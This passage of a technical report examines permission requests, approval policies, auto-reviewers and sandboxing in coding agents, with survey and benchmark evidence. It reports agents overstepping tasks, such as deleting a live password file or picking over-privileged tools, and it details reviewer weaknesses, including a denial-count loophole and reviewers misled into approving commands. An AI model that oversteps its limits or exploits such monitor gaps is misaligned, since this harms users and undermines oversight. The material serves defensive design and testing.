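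However, if refusals make an overnight job fail a few times because one folder is missing from its profile, the person who scheduled it may give up and remove the sandbox. It is better to add that folder before the job starts, when the developer can read every path. OpenAI similarly advises users of the automatic reviewer to add narrow writable folders or command rules when it has to handle too many routine actions, instead of teaching it to approve them all.

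Default denial works only if the developer can grant access in advance. In a proposed fix for OpenCode, radical-beard (2026) describes two faults that made the `opencode run` command unusable for automation. If the model asked the user a question, the program waited forever for a reply. The program also automatically rejected every permission request, which blocked any tool configured to ask first.

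### Refusals under `never` and granular policies

Under the `never` policy, Codex sends failures back to the model. *fix: approval issue*, an early change to its source code, deals with commands that the sandbox blocks. Codex doesn't retry them outside the sandbox, and it gives the model a short message based on the command's output. OpenOxide quotes a source code comment that describes the whole policy as "No approval ever; failures go to model".

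OpenAI doesn't document the exact reply the `request_permissions` tool returns under the `never` policy. It is probably an empty set of permissions, which is how a client refuses such a request. A tester can check by enabling the tool, setting the policy to `never` and having the model request access to a harmless folder.

A new design should also give the model a reason, such as "Nobody can approve requests during this run." An empty list by itself looks the same as a user's refusal of one folder, so the model might waste time requesting a smaller folder.

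A granular policy refuses some kinds of prompt and leaves others on. OpenAI's *feat*, the change that introduced an early version, called it `Reject`. The current version has five switches, and `false` means that Codex refuses that kind of prompt automatically. The last column gives the values in OpenAI's example:

| Switch | Prompts it covers | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| `request_permissions` | Calls to the separate permission tool | `false` |
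| `sandbox_approval` | Sandbox approvals, including permissions attached to a command | `true` |
| `rules` | Prompts that come from command rules | `true` |
| `mcp_elicitations` | Prompts from outside tool servers | `true` |
| `skill_approval` | Scripts in skills, which are packaged instructions for the agent | `false` |

With these values, Codex denies calls to the tool without messaging the client, according to *codex-app-server*, so the user may never learn of the request. But the model can still cause a prompt by attaching the same permissions to a command, so an unattended job that uses a granular policy needs both `request_permissions` and `sandbox_approval` to be `false`.

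Turning requests off doesn't cancel an earlier grant. If the user has already allowed network access for the turn, later commands in that turn keep it, even though Codex now denies every new request.

### How Auto-review answers a request

Auto-review, also known as Guardian, has a second Codex agent decide on approval requests in place of the user. OpenAI keeps the two agents separate because the main agent is trying to finish the task and may treat a permission boundary as an obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether a particular action should go ahead.

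Codex sends the reviewer the exact request and a shortened transcript. The transcript usually contains the user's messages, the updates the agent showed the user, and the relevant tool calls with their output. It leaves out the main agent's hidden reasoning. The reviewer can run read-only checks to find missing information, but OpenAI says the reviewer rarely does this.

The reviewer looks for signs that the action would send out private data, search for credentials, weaken security for a long time or destroy something. OpenAI describes how the decision depends on risk:

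| Risk | Decision |
|---|---|
| Low or medium | The action can go ahead if the policy allows it |
| High | The action also needs enough authorisation from the user, and no deny rule may match it |
| Critical | The reviewer denies it |

In an unattended job, the only user message may be the prompt that started it. A developer who expects a high-risk step, such as sending results to a customer's server, should therefore name the step and the server in that prompt, though the policy may still forbid the step.

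If the reviewer approves the action, it runs, and the capping rule still limits any answer to a `request_permissions` call. If the reviewer denies the action, Codex passes the reviewer's reasons to the main agent and tells it not to seek the same result by a workaround. The agent can continue with a safer method or stop and ask the user.

Codex doesn't run the action if it can't build the reviewer's prompt, the review session fails, or it can't interpret the result. It also doesn't run the action after a timeout, but it tells the main agent that a timeout alone doesn't show that the action is unsafe. Trying again is reasonable after a timeout, but much less so after a denial.

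**Repeated denials.** Codex interrupts a turn after 3 denials in a row, or after 10 denials in the last 50 reviews of that turn. Any other result resets the count of consecutive denials. An agent that repeatedly receives two denials and then an approval never reaches three in a row, but Codex stops it at the fourteenth review, when it receives its tenth denial. If the reviewer denies every sixth request, the agent reaches neither limit and can keep making requests, because 50 reviews in a row contain at most nine denials.

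In the terminal version, a user can type `/approve` and choose a recently denied action to allow one retry of that exact action. The reviewer receives the user's decision and checks the retry, but can still deny it if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial. This doesn't help a job running overnight, but Codex keeps the reviewer's transcripts under `~/.codex/sessions` by default, so the developer can read them the next day and decide whether the job needs a wider profile.

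When Codex operates other applications through its Computer Use feature, approvals for those applications still go to a person instead of the reviewer, so a job that depends on one can still get stuck. An earlier version had a similar problem. Setting `smart_approvals = true` in the configuration file made automatic review available but didn't select the reviewer, according to OpenAI's history of the feature.

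Auto-review checks only actions that need approval, so it wouldn't catch malicious code planted inside the workspace. It can also make mistakes, so a job where one wrong approval could do serious damage should use `never`.

### Automatic answers in client code

A client can also answer requests itself. Codex SDK, a library for controlling Codex from the Elixir programming language, lets developers write a hook, a function that the library calls whenever Codex needs an approval. The hook's reply to a permission request determines what the library sends back:

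| The hook returns | The library sends Codex |
|---|---|
| `:allow` | Everything in the request, for this turn |
| `{:allow, permissions: subset}` | The part of `subset` that the request also contains, for this turn |
| `{:allow, permissions: subset, scope: :session}` | The same part, for the session |
| `{:deny, reason}` | No permissions, for this turn |

The first row is the dangerous one in unattended use, and the cap doesn't help with it. When the model asks to run a command, `:allow` approves only that command. When the model asks for permissions, `:allow` grants every folder it listed, and network access if it asked for that too, to all commands for the rest of the turn.

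To refuse a permission request, the client returns an empty set of permissions instead of the `decline` it would send for a command. The documented format for this response has no field for a reason, so the text in `{:deny, reason}` probably never reaches the model.

A developer can allow every permission request without writing `:allow`. Codex SDK's *Codex.Approvals.Hook behaviour* describes a separate function for each kind of approval. Only `review_tool` is compulsory, and if a hook has no `review_permissions` function, the library allows permission requests by default. If a developer writes only a strict `review_command` function that approves nothing but `npm test`, and the model uses `request_permissions` to request network access and write access to the home folder, the library still grants both.

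A hook for an unattended job should therefore include this:

```elixir
@impl true
def review_permissions(_event, _context, _opts) do
  {:deny, "No approver in this run"}
end
```

If the job is known to need a particular folder, the function can return that folder as the subset instead. It should take the folder from the job's own settings, because copying it from the request would let the model set its own permissions. The library's sample code for a manual approval loop copies the whole request into the answer. That makes sense when a user has just clicked Allow, but if a developer pastes the code into a script, it will approve everything the model requests.

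A hook can also pass the question to someone elsewhere. The library's example posts it to a Slack channel and returns `{:error, :timeout}` if nobody replies in time. The documentation doesn't cover what the library then sends to Codex, so it would be safer for the hook to return a denial instead of the error.

Other client libraries have chosen different defaults:

- **Return an error.** In Snowflake's *Handle approvals and user input*, a program that has no approval function gets an error when a request arrives. The developer finds the omission on the first run.
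- **Decline.** OpenClaw, which can run Codex as one of its agents, declines an approval request from a tool server if it can't match the request's format to its own.
- **Allow.** Rivet's *Approvals* describes a policy whose default is `allow_all`. A developer can subscribe to the session's events, expecting to see requests there, but the policy answers them unless the developer has also set it to `ask`.

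Rivet's default doesn't add file or network permissions to the virtual machine the agent runs in, so it is less alarming than it sounds. But an approval in Codex widens the sandbox, so its clients should copy one of the other two defaults.

OpenAI's Codex also supports `PermissionRequest` hooks outside the client. These run a script that can approve the request, deny it or give no decision, in which case the user can still answer. Giving no decision suits a script that only plays a sound to alert the user. In an unattended run, a script that crashes or prints nothing could leave the request waiting, so the script needs to explicitly deny every case it doesn't recognise.

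### A continuous-integration job

Continuous integration means automatically building and testing each change to a project on a server. OpenAI recommends `--sandbox read-only --ask-for-approval never` for the simplest Codex job of this kind, which reviews code without changing it.

Suppose a team instead wants Codex to repair failing date tests each night and leave a summary in `/srv/ci/reports`, outside the workspace. The developer knows about the folder beforehand, so it belongs in the profile:

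```toml
approval_policy = "never"
default_permissions = "nightly-fix"

[permissions.nightly-fix]
extends = ":workspace"

[permissions.nightly-fix.filesystem]
"/srv/ci/reports" = "write"
```

The server then runs these commands, stopping if one of them fails:

```sh
rm -f /srv/ci/reports/summary.md
npm ci
codex exec "Fix the failing date tests. Write a summary to /srv/ci/reports/summary.md."
npm test
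test -s /srv/ci/reports/summary.md
```

`npm ci` installs the libraries listed in the project's lock file before the agent starts, so the agent can work without the network. `codex exec` runs Codex without its interactive screen. The command leaves out the `--sandbox` flag because permission profiles don't combine with the older sandbox settings.

If the model decides it needs another library, it can't download one. It may find a fix that uses the installed libraries, or explain in the summary what was missing. The developer can read that explanation in the morning and add the library if they agree.

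The server needs the last two commands to check that the tests pass and the summary exists, because Codex may finish normally without completing the task. OpenAI promises only a best effort within the limits the user sets. Because `npm test` runs outside Codex's sandbox and executes code the agent may have changed, the server should run it without access to passwords or deployment keys.

A wrong default shows up in different ways:

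| What the developer sees | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The job makes no progress until the server's time limit ends it | A prompt is waiting for a person |
| The job stops at a blocked folder or host | Codex refuses requests, and the profile lacks something the job needs |
| The turn ends after several denials | Auto-review has reached one of its limits |
| The job passes, but the log shows access that nobody reviewed | A client or hook allows requests by default |

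The last fault is the worst because it doesn't make anything fail, so a team could run such a job for months before reading the log closely enough to notice.

A simple test is to have the job request access to a throwaway file it shouldn't be able to write to. Simplified Guide's *approval policy set* does something similar by asking Codex to create a file in `/tmp` during a read-only session. The nightly job would need a file somewhere else, such as the home folder, because `:workspace` already lets commands write to `/tmp`.

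The test should then check that the file doesn't exist. In Simplified Guide's example, the model replies that it can't create the file because the session is read-only, but it may have read that in its instructions without trying to create it. The test prompt should tell the model to request access first and then attempt the write.

Upgrades can change the defaults too. Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026) lists several changes that affect build servers:

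- Version 0.149.0 retired the `untrusted` policy, although OpenAI's sample configuration still listed it in September.
- The same version made Codex fail when a configuration file contains a setting it doesn't recognise.
- An early release of version 0.152.0 removed `--full-auto` from `codex exec`. Many older scripts used this flag, which selected the `workspace-write` sandbox with no prompts.

The second change helps here because, if a program ignores a misspelt `approval_policy`, the job runs under the default policy and the developer gets no warning. The Elixir library had a similar fault, leaving the approval policy out of its message to Codex when a granular policy was malformed. It now rejects the malformed policy.

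### Claude Code's unattended modes

Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes several ways to run Claude Code without a person answering permission requests. The command `claude -p` runs a prompt without an interactive session.

| Mode | What happens to an action that would normally need approval |
|---|---|
| Manual, with `claude -p` | Claude Code denies it unless a rule, hook or program approves it |
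| `dontAsk` | Claude Code denies it unless a rule or hook has approved it in advance |
| `auto` | A second model, the classifier, allows or blocks it |
| `bypassPermissions` | It runs, with a few exceptions |

`dontAsk` is the closest equivalent to Codex's `never`, and Anthropic recommends it for build servers. The agent can still read files in its working directories, run read-only commands, and do anything the developer has listed in allow rules. Claude Code also refuses tools that need a reply from the user, including the one the model uses to ask questions, so the run never waits for input. According to Anthropic's guide for developers, Claude Code doesn't call the `canUseTool` function in this mode, even if the developer has written one to answer requests.

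The Manual row depends on the version. Since 2.1.302, `claude -p` starts in Manual mode if nobody has chosen another. Earlier versions could start in `auto`, for example when the user had turned off telemetry. With the same script, Claude Code could therefore refuse a command on one server and send it to the classifier on another, so a build script should always name its mode.

Claude Code's `bypassPermissions` mode is an example of how turning off permission prompts can also grant permission. The sandbox is a separate setting, so a user can keep it on in this mode. But by default, Claude Code can retry a sandboxed command outside the sandbox, and `bypassPermissions` can approve that retry without a prompt. Anthropic offers a strict sandbox mode that turns off the retry, and advises using `bypassPermissions` only in isolated environments, such as containers without internet access.

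The `auto` mode resembles Auto-review, but the two reviewers see different evidence. When Claude Code sends its own requests to the classifier, it removes the results of tool calls so that hostile text in a file or web page can't influence the classifier directly. The Codex reviewer sees relevant tool output, so it can check the agent's account against what happened, but it also reads text that an attacker may have written.

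`auto` mode controls network access with something close to the host list that the section on writing requests recommends. Sandboxed commands start without network access. The model attaches a list of the hosts a command needs, the classifier reviews the list and the command together, and an approval gives that one command access to only those hosts. An allow rule for the command doesn't skip this review, because the rule doesn't cover the hosts.

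The products also differ after repeated refusals. In an interactive session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user once the classifier has blocked 3 actions in a row or 20 in total. A `claude -p` run usually has nobody to prompt, so Claude Code refuses the action and the agent keeps working. Codex would interrupt the turn. Continuing lets the agent finish other parts of the job, but each new attempt is another chance for the classifier to make a mistake, so stopping is probably safer for unattended work.

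If the classifier's reply is unreadable, or Anthropic's server returns no verdict, Claude Code blocks the action, as Codex does. When the server reviews actions, Claude Code can also stop the turn after ten responses in a row without a verdict.

Claude Code puts a time limit on some permission prompts in case the user is away. In the terminal, if the agent tries to delete an important directory such as the home folder in `auto` or `bypassPermissions` mode, Claude Code shows a prompt with a two-minute countdown. Pressing any key stops the countdown. If it runs out, Claude Code denies the command and tells the model what to do instead. After three unanswered prompts, it denies further deletions of this kind immediately, until the user sends a new message.

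Codex could handle permission requests the same way. At present the turn pauses until the client replies, so a developer who leaves for lunch just before a request may return to find the turn still paused. If the request were refused automatically after a countdown, the agent could continue under its baseline permissions, and the client could list the refused request for the developer to reconsider.

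## Evidence on how requests are made and judged

How much the cap protects a user depends on how narrow the models' requests are and how carefully people and programs judge them, because the cap can't narrow an overly broad request or make anyone read a request before approving it. Researchers published a good deal about this in 2026, but nearly all of it concerns approving commands.

Granting a permission differs from approving a command because the permission also covers later commands that the user hasn't seen. Results for commands may therefore overestimate how well users judge permission requests. They could also underestimate it, because a folder name in a permission request is easier to read than a long line of shell code.

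### How often people stop a dangerous command

The largest experiment appears in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, which Anthropic published in August 2026 to explain the change. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer, without ever running the command.

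The testers stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also gives the two cells where the testers and auto mode disagreed, and the others follow from the totals:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

Going by these figures, a person checking whatever auto mode let through would have caught only 6 of the 116 commands it missed.

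The testers also did worse in long sessions, stopping about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue, in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different groups of testers.

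The testers weren't risking their own projects, and developers might check a command more carefully if it could delete their own work. The test contained only dangerous commands, so it doesn't measure how often auto mode blocks harmless ones, and a reviewer that refused everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, though the gap is very large.

Figures from ordinary use are consistent with this but harder to interpret. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts and reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. Most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, which a careful user would also approve. People also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, such as preferring a different design.

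The company also re-examined sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. These are shares of flagged sessions, so they are weak evidence of how common such harm is overall. Users chose their own mode, and the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

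### What developers say they do

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 people who use coding agents about how often they approved seven types of action without close review. Of these, 64% said they often did so for at least one type. By type, the share ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet, outside services or connected tools.

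When Codex requests network access, it can only ask for the whole network. Network access is therefore typically the broadest item in its requests, and it is also the kind of permission that developers check least.

Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were not clearly more careful about its actions. Among them, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference small enough to be chance. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to often approve something without close review than those who knew of none (70% compared with 43%). Heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more actions, but the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

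Developers who inspected diffs, which are line-by-line records of code changes, were more careful with four types of action, including destructive commands and access to secrets. A diff gives developers something concrete to check, and a permission prompt that listed the exact folders and hosts might help in a similar way. However, Wu and colleagues only hypothesize that such previews help, and leave this for others to test.

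The survey's findings are all self-reported, and it did not cover allowlists, which let developers approve some actions in advance. Approving a familiar, low-risk action without studying it can be sensible.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked about permission prompts more directly. They interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Respondents could choose more than one description of their habits:

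| What respondents say | Share |
|---|---|
| They read requests carefully | 47.7% |
| They skim requests | 33.6% |
| They check which file the request names | 31.8% |
| They look mainly at the command or title | 25.2% |
| They approve by default | 20.6% |
| They have become less careful over time | 33.6% |

Nearly half say they read carefully, but only about one in seven of Anthropic's testers stopped the planted command. These are different groups of people, so the figures don't prove that anyone is exaggerating. However, Salerno and colleagues think more people have probably grown less careful than admit it.

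Some of the answers support narrow requests. 81.3% of respondents said they were more likely to grant access when its scope was clearly bounded. However, 98.1% said the same of read-only access, which isn't harmless once a command can also reach the internet.

Most people (82.2%) also said they were more likely to agree in a controlled environment, and three of the interviewees said they paid less attention there because they relied on the sandbox. Relying on the sandbox is reasonable for a command that stays inside it, but it is a poor reason to approve a permission request, because approval changes the sandbox.

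Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools let users say whether they are refusing one action or ruling out a whole approach. The same distinction would be useful when a user grants only part of a request. A developer who unticks `~/.npm` may object to that folder, or may not want the library installed at all, and the missing item doesn't show which.

### Answers that are broader than the question

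The cap assumes that an answer may be too broad, and the rules people write for themselves suggest that this is common. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules cover an interpreter, a program that runs code. A rule such as `Bash(python:*)` lets the agent run any Python code, so in practice it can do almost anything.

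*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same habit inside OpenAI, where a sizable minority of users allowed every command beginning with `python`. One person had set `codex exec --yolo` to run automatically. That command starts another copy of Codex with no sandbox and no approvals.

A user who sees one Python command and then allows all of them grants far more than the agent asked for. If the user did this in reply to a `request_permissions` call, the cap would discard the excess, but it doesn't apply to rules in a settings file. Claude Code addresses part of this problem: while auto mode is on, it suspends allow rules that permit arbitrary code.

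People might guard better against an AI agent's overreach if they set its limits calmly in advance. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, such as booking a ride to the airport. Seven went beyond the assigned task, including reading private messages and buying a lounge pass.

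People in one group decided on every action themselves. In a second group, a model handled the safer actions and passed the other ten, including all seven that went too far, to the person. People in the third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private data.

The group with its own rules blocked the fewest excessive actions, about 40%, compared with 59.6% for the people who decided on everything and 53.9% for those helped by the model. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference from the people who decided on everything remained statistically significant.

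Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left the decision to a later prompt, and then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were prompted about. These approvals accounted for 133 of the 148 excessive actions that ran in this group. The "never" rules blocked all 31 of the excessive actions they covered.

Yan studied everyday tasks in sessions of about 11 minutes, so developers may behave differently over a working day. Some of the later participants also went straight into the rules group instead of being randomly assigned. Still, the result favours a firm ceiling for anything a user or company is sure about, because the protection from an "ask" rule depends on how well someone later answers the request.

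### How accurate automatic reviewers are

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate how Auto-review works in practice with a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI:

| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Went to the reviewer | 720 |
| Approved by the reviewer | 713 |
| Denied by the reviewer | 7 |

After four of the denials, Codex continued in a safer way, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. The sandbox spared the user far more decisions than the reviewer did, but the reviewer removed nearly all the remaining interruptions. OpenAI estimates that Codex stops for a person about 200 times less often than under manual approval.

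The snapshot can't show whether the 713 approvals were right. In a separate sample from March 2026, the reviewer approved 99.1% of requests that users had approved, which OpenAI presents as a measure of convenience. This agreement isn't evidence of good judgement if the users were approving by habit.

For safety, OpenAI measured recall, the share of bad cases that the reviewer denies:

| Test | Recall |
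|---|---|
| Synthetic cases of an agent going too far | 90.3% |
| Synthetic prompt injection: running remote code, stealing secrets or uploading data | 99.3% |
| MonitoringBench, hard version | 96.1% |

The first test is the most relevant to over-broad requests. It covers agents that weaken security, do something irreversible or transfer data by accident. The reviewer missed nearly one in ten of these cases. The prompt-injection score drops to 90.2% when it includes destructive deletions and data tampering, although OpenAI considers most of the extra misses not very serious. On MonitoringBench, the reviewer passes if it would reject any action in a run, so it gets several chances to notice the same problem.

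Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review "should not be treated as a guarantee of security". People and programs testing it for weaknesses misled it into approving commands. A model that hides its intentions could also write a request that looks harmless.

Accuracy seems to depend heavily on how obvious the problem is. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises AmPermBench, a test that used deliberately ambiguous instructions. Of 253 actions, 142 exceeded what the user had authorised, and auto mode allowed 115 (81%) of those. It also blocked about a fifth of the acceptable actions. The test used Claude Sonnet 4.6, an older model than those in Anthropic's August evaluations, so the current figure may be better. But a request for access to a slightly larger folder than the task needs resembles these ambiguous cases more than it resembles a planted, clearly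 dangerous command.

Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier with help from Apollo Research, an AI safety company that inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions. The share of attacks that auto mode missed fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic's engineers had never seen some of those attacks, so the improvement didn't come only from patching known examples.

Another approach is to predict whether the user would grant a permission. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) describes a model that was right 94.4% of the time when it was highly confident, but 66.9% of the time when it had no earlier decisions to use. It also reports that users tend to grant agents too much access to their data, so a model that predicted those users' decisions perfectly would also grant too much.

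### Why the OpenAI and Anthropic figures don't compare

Anthropic's auto mode blocked 89% of the planted commands, and OpenAI's Auto-review denied 90.3% of the synthetic cases of agents going too far. These rates come from different kinds of tests. Anthropic chose commands that were clearly dangerous, while OpenAI's cases depend partly on what the user had wanted, which is often harder to judge.

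Codex sends its reviewer only the actions that need to cross the sandbox boundary, while Claude Code sends most tool calls to its classifier. Auto-review's approval rate of about 99% therefore doesn't mean it is laxer than the people who approve 97% of Claude Code's prompts. Since OpenAI had no group of people judge the same dangerous cases, we can't tell from its results whether Auto-review judges them better than a Codex user would.

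A fair comparison would give every reviewer the same commands. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) does this for several systems by changing only the approval step, although Claude Code's auto mode still has to run inside Claude Code.

Anthropic also paid Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, to test both products against the same attacks. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each, all with malicious instructions hidden in material the agent would read.

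| Model and mode | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in auto mode | 0% |
| Anthropic's latest models in `bypassPermissions` mode | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with full access | 19.03% |

About two-thirds fewer attacks succeeded in Auto-review mode than with full access. The Claude models resisted almost every attack without a reviewer, so auto mode had very little to stop. The test is therefore better evidence about the models than about how well the two reviewers judge requests. It also left out the protections in each company's own browser extension, and OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

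### How far agents go beyond the task

A model that does more than the user asked will probably also request more than it needs. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the first behavior, doing more than asked, in 500 harmless tasks and about 7,500 runs, using Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and OpenHands.

In one task, the user casually asks the agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are junk, and one is `.env.old`, the only copy of the passwords for a live system. A careful agent would delete the junk and ask about the rest. Three of the four products deleted the passwords.

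The wording of the task made a large difference to how often agents overstepped. In a set of paired scenarios, Claude Code never overstepped when the instructions spelled out what it was allowed to touch, but did so in 17.1% of them when Qu and colleagues removed only that passage. Rates also varied by product. OpenHands, which stops to ask before continuing, overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs, depending on the model, compared with 5.4% to 27.7% for the other three products.

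A user who states the limits of a job may therefore get narrower permission requests, but Qu and colleagues didn't test that, and they ran their agents with permission prompts turned off. The cap wouldn't have prevented the deletion of `.env.old` if the folder was the workspace, where an agent can delete files without requesting permission.

In *SNARE* (2026), a follow-up with 10,000 runs, agents went too far in 19.51% of harmless tasks. The researchers built those tasks to draw out this behaviour, so the rate in everyday work is probably lower.

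*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested a choice closer to the one a model faces when it writes a request. The researchers gave 11 models 544 simulated tasks, each with three narrow tools and three that had more power or reached more data. Any of the six could do the job. To see how the models handled setbacks, the researchers made the narrow tools fail temporarily, for example with a connection error.

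Six of the models used a more powerful tool than necessary in over 30% of the tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 did so in under 10%, but setbacks affected even these models. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in 5 tasks, after trying one narrow tool in 13 tasks, and after trying two in 35 tasks.

Similarly, if `npm install` fails because the registry is briefly unavailable, the model may conclude that it lacks permission and ask to run the command outside the sandbox. Telling the models to prefer narrow tools gave only limited protection after failures, while extra training worked better. These models are several versions old, and they already had access to all the tools, so the rates don't carry over to permission requests in current products.

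### How agents work when they can't ask

Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, measured how much restrictions reduce AI agents' performance. They ran 12 models on 89 programming tasks, first with no restrictions and then under stricter policies. The strictest removed administrator rights, allowed writes in only a few folders and limited the network to a list of about 200 domains. The agents had no way to request more access. Nobody told them about the limits, so they learned of them only when something failed.

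Every model did worse under the strictest policy. Success rates fell by between 7.1 and 18.3 percentage points, and the average cost of a task rose by between 16% and 167%. Seven of the tasks were impossible under that policy. On the other 82, the runs ended like this:

| Result | No restrictions | Strictest policy |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 72.5% | 65.1% |
| Out of time | 12.0% | 16.4% |
| Wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% |
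| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.7% |

The agents rarely gave up. In two closely studied tasks, the typical cost roughly tripled, almost entirely because the agent worked around the block, for example by compiling its tools from source. Runs that hit the network limit averaged 10.5 blocked attempts. A clear message that the network was closed might have prevented some of them.

Most of the drop in success came from 32 tasks whose usual solution broke the policy, where the success rate fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. The rate barely changed on the 50 tasks whose usual solution was permitted. Mid-task requests should be most useful for tasks like those 32. But Davidovich and colleagues didn't give the agents a way to ask for permissions, so nobody knows how much of the lost success a narrow grant would have recovered.

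### The missing studies of permission requests

No published study appears to have measured how often coding agents request more access than an ordinary task needs, or whether users would narrow such a request if they could.

*From Approval to Abuse* (2026) shows that text in an untrusted repository can influence how much reusable permission Codex CLI and Claude Code request. It studies attacks, so it doesn't measure how often agents request too much permission in normal work. Anthropic describes a case in which an employee asked for read-only access to billing data and Claude chose a cloud role with full administrative control. Auto mode caught the mismatch, but we can't tell from one incident how often it misses them.

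*"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) tests how agents that operate a phone respond to its permission pop-ups. The agents regularly granted too much access, even when nobody was trying to trick them, though results varied a good deal between models. This suggests that a reviewing program may tend to approve access that would let the task continue. However, the agents in the study were answering pop-ups during their own tasks, while Auto-review uses a separate agent to avoid the pressure to finish one's own task.

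*Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a task needs the permissions that a repository's instruction files ask an agent to use. The method runs the task with all of the permissions, then removes one and runs it again. If both runs pass the same tests, the task didn't need that permission. The method flagged all 314 malicious files in the paper's collection and wrongly flagged 3 of 85 harmless ones, at an average of 44 seconds and $0.22 per file. For the npm request, it would show whether the install still works without write access to `~/.npm`. It requires tests that define success, so it suits a set of sample tasks better than a live prompt.

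In *Ajar*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) test reviewers by asking about actions the agent never attempted. In one example, where the task is to read a landlord's notice and update a rent payment, they also ask the defence whether it would allow a different payment or the reading of another file. The five systems they tested, including auto mode, left very different amounts of unnecessary access open. Two of them scored almost the same on that measure, but the agent's task completion rate was 37 percentage points higher with one than with the other. A tester could check permission requests in the same way, by showing the reviewer a request for `~/.npm` and a request for the whole home folder for the same install.

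None of this evidence covers people who can grant part of a request. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents and found large gaps in user control, but it compared designs and didn't test how people use them. A fairly simple experiment could show half the participants a prompt with only Allow and Deny, and the other half a prompt with a checkbox for each item. Some requests would include a folder the task doesn't need, and the researchers would count how often people left it out. They should also count how often people removed something the task did need, since a cap that people use badly could just cause installs to fail.

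Companies that run their own Codex client could collect rougher evidence now by recording each request, what was granted and the access that commands then used. But in the survey by Wu and colleagues, only 20% of developers logged or audited what their agents did.

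## Enforcing the result and testing that the cap holds

The answer to a permission request protects the user only if commands run with the permissions in the grant. Codex must then add the grant to the baseline, turn the combined rules into a sandbox and start the command inside it. A mistake in any of these steps can undo the cap even when the grant is correct.

### From the stored grant to a running command

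Suppose a developer's profile extends `:workspace` and denies access to `/srv/data/keys`. The model requests write access to `/srv/data`, and the developer approves. Before the next command, Codex goes through roughly these steps:

1. It takes the baseline permissions.
2. It adds the grants still in force, here write access to `/srv/data`.
3. It keeps the deny rules from the baseline and from the grants.
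4. It checks the combined rules against the administrator's requirements and against what the operating system can enforce.
5. It builds a sandbox from the rules and starts the command.

Leaving out the temporary folders and `.agents`, the combined file rules are:

```text
read    /
write   /home/dana/shop
read    /home/dana/shop/.git
read    /home/dana/shop/.codex
write   /srv/data
deny    /srv/data/keys
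```

The capping formula would allow access to `/srv/data/keys` here, because the request and the answer both cover all of `/srv/data`. Codex's merge is stricter and keeps the folder blocked. That seems right, since the prompt for `/srv/data` would not have reminded the developer that `keys` was inside it.

The effect of a grant that names a protected path directly is harder to predict. If the merge follows the precedence that OpenAI documents for profiles, `deny` overrides `write` on the same path, so a grant for `/srv/data/keys` has no effect. A grant for the single file `/srv/data/keys/public.pem` works because it is more specific. The baseline rule for `.git` is `read`, which `write` overrides on the same path, so approving write access to `.git` could also make the Git hooks writable. On Linux, though, Codex protects `.git` again while it builds the sandbox. A tester should try all three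 grants on each platform.

Codex also has to show clients the same rules that it enforces. In April 2026, bolinfest changed Codex to derive the active profile from the settings already limited by `requirements.toml`, because a separately stored copy could drift from them. Codex returns this profile when a client starts, resumes or forks a conversation. If something outside Codex enforces the sandbox, Codex returns `null` instead of an approximate profile, because a client could accidentally change the sandbox by sending the approximation back.

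### What each operating system can enforce

Many products isolate programs in a container or a virtual machine. OpenAI instead uses each operating system's sandboxing features, so that commands run in the developer's existing environment with the tools already installed there. One profile therefore depends on several quite different mechanisms.

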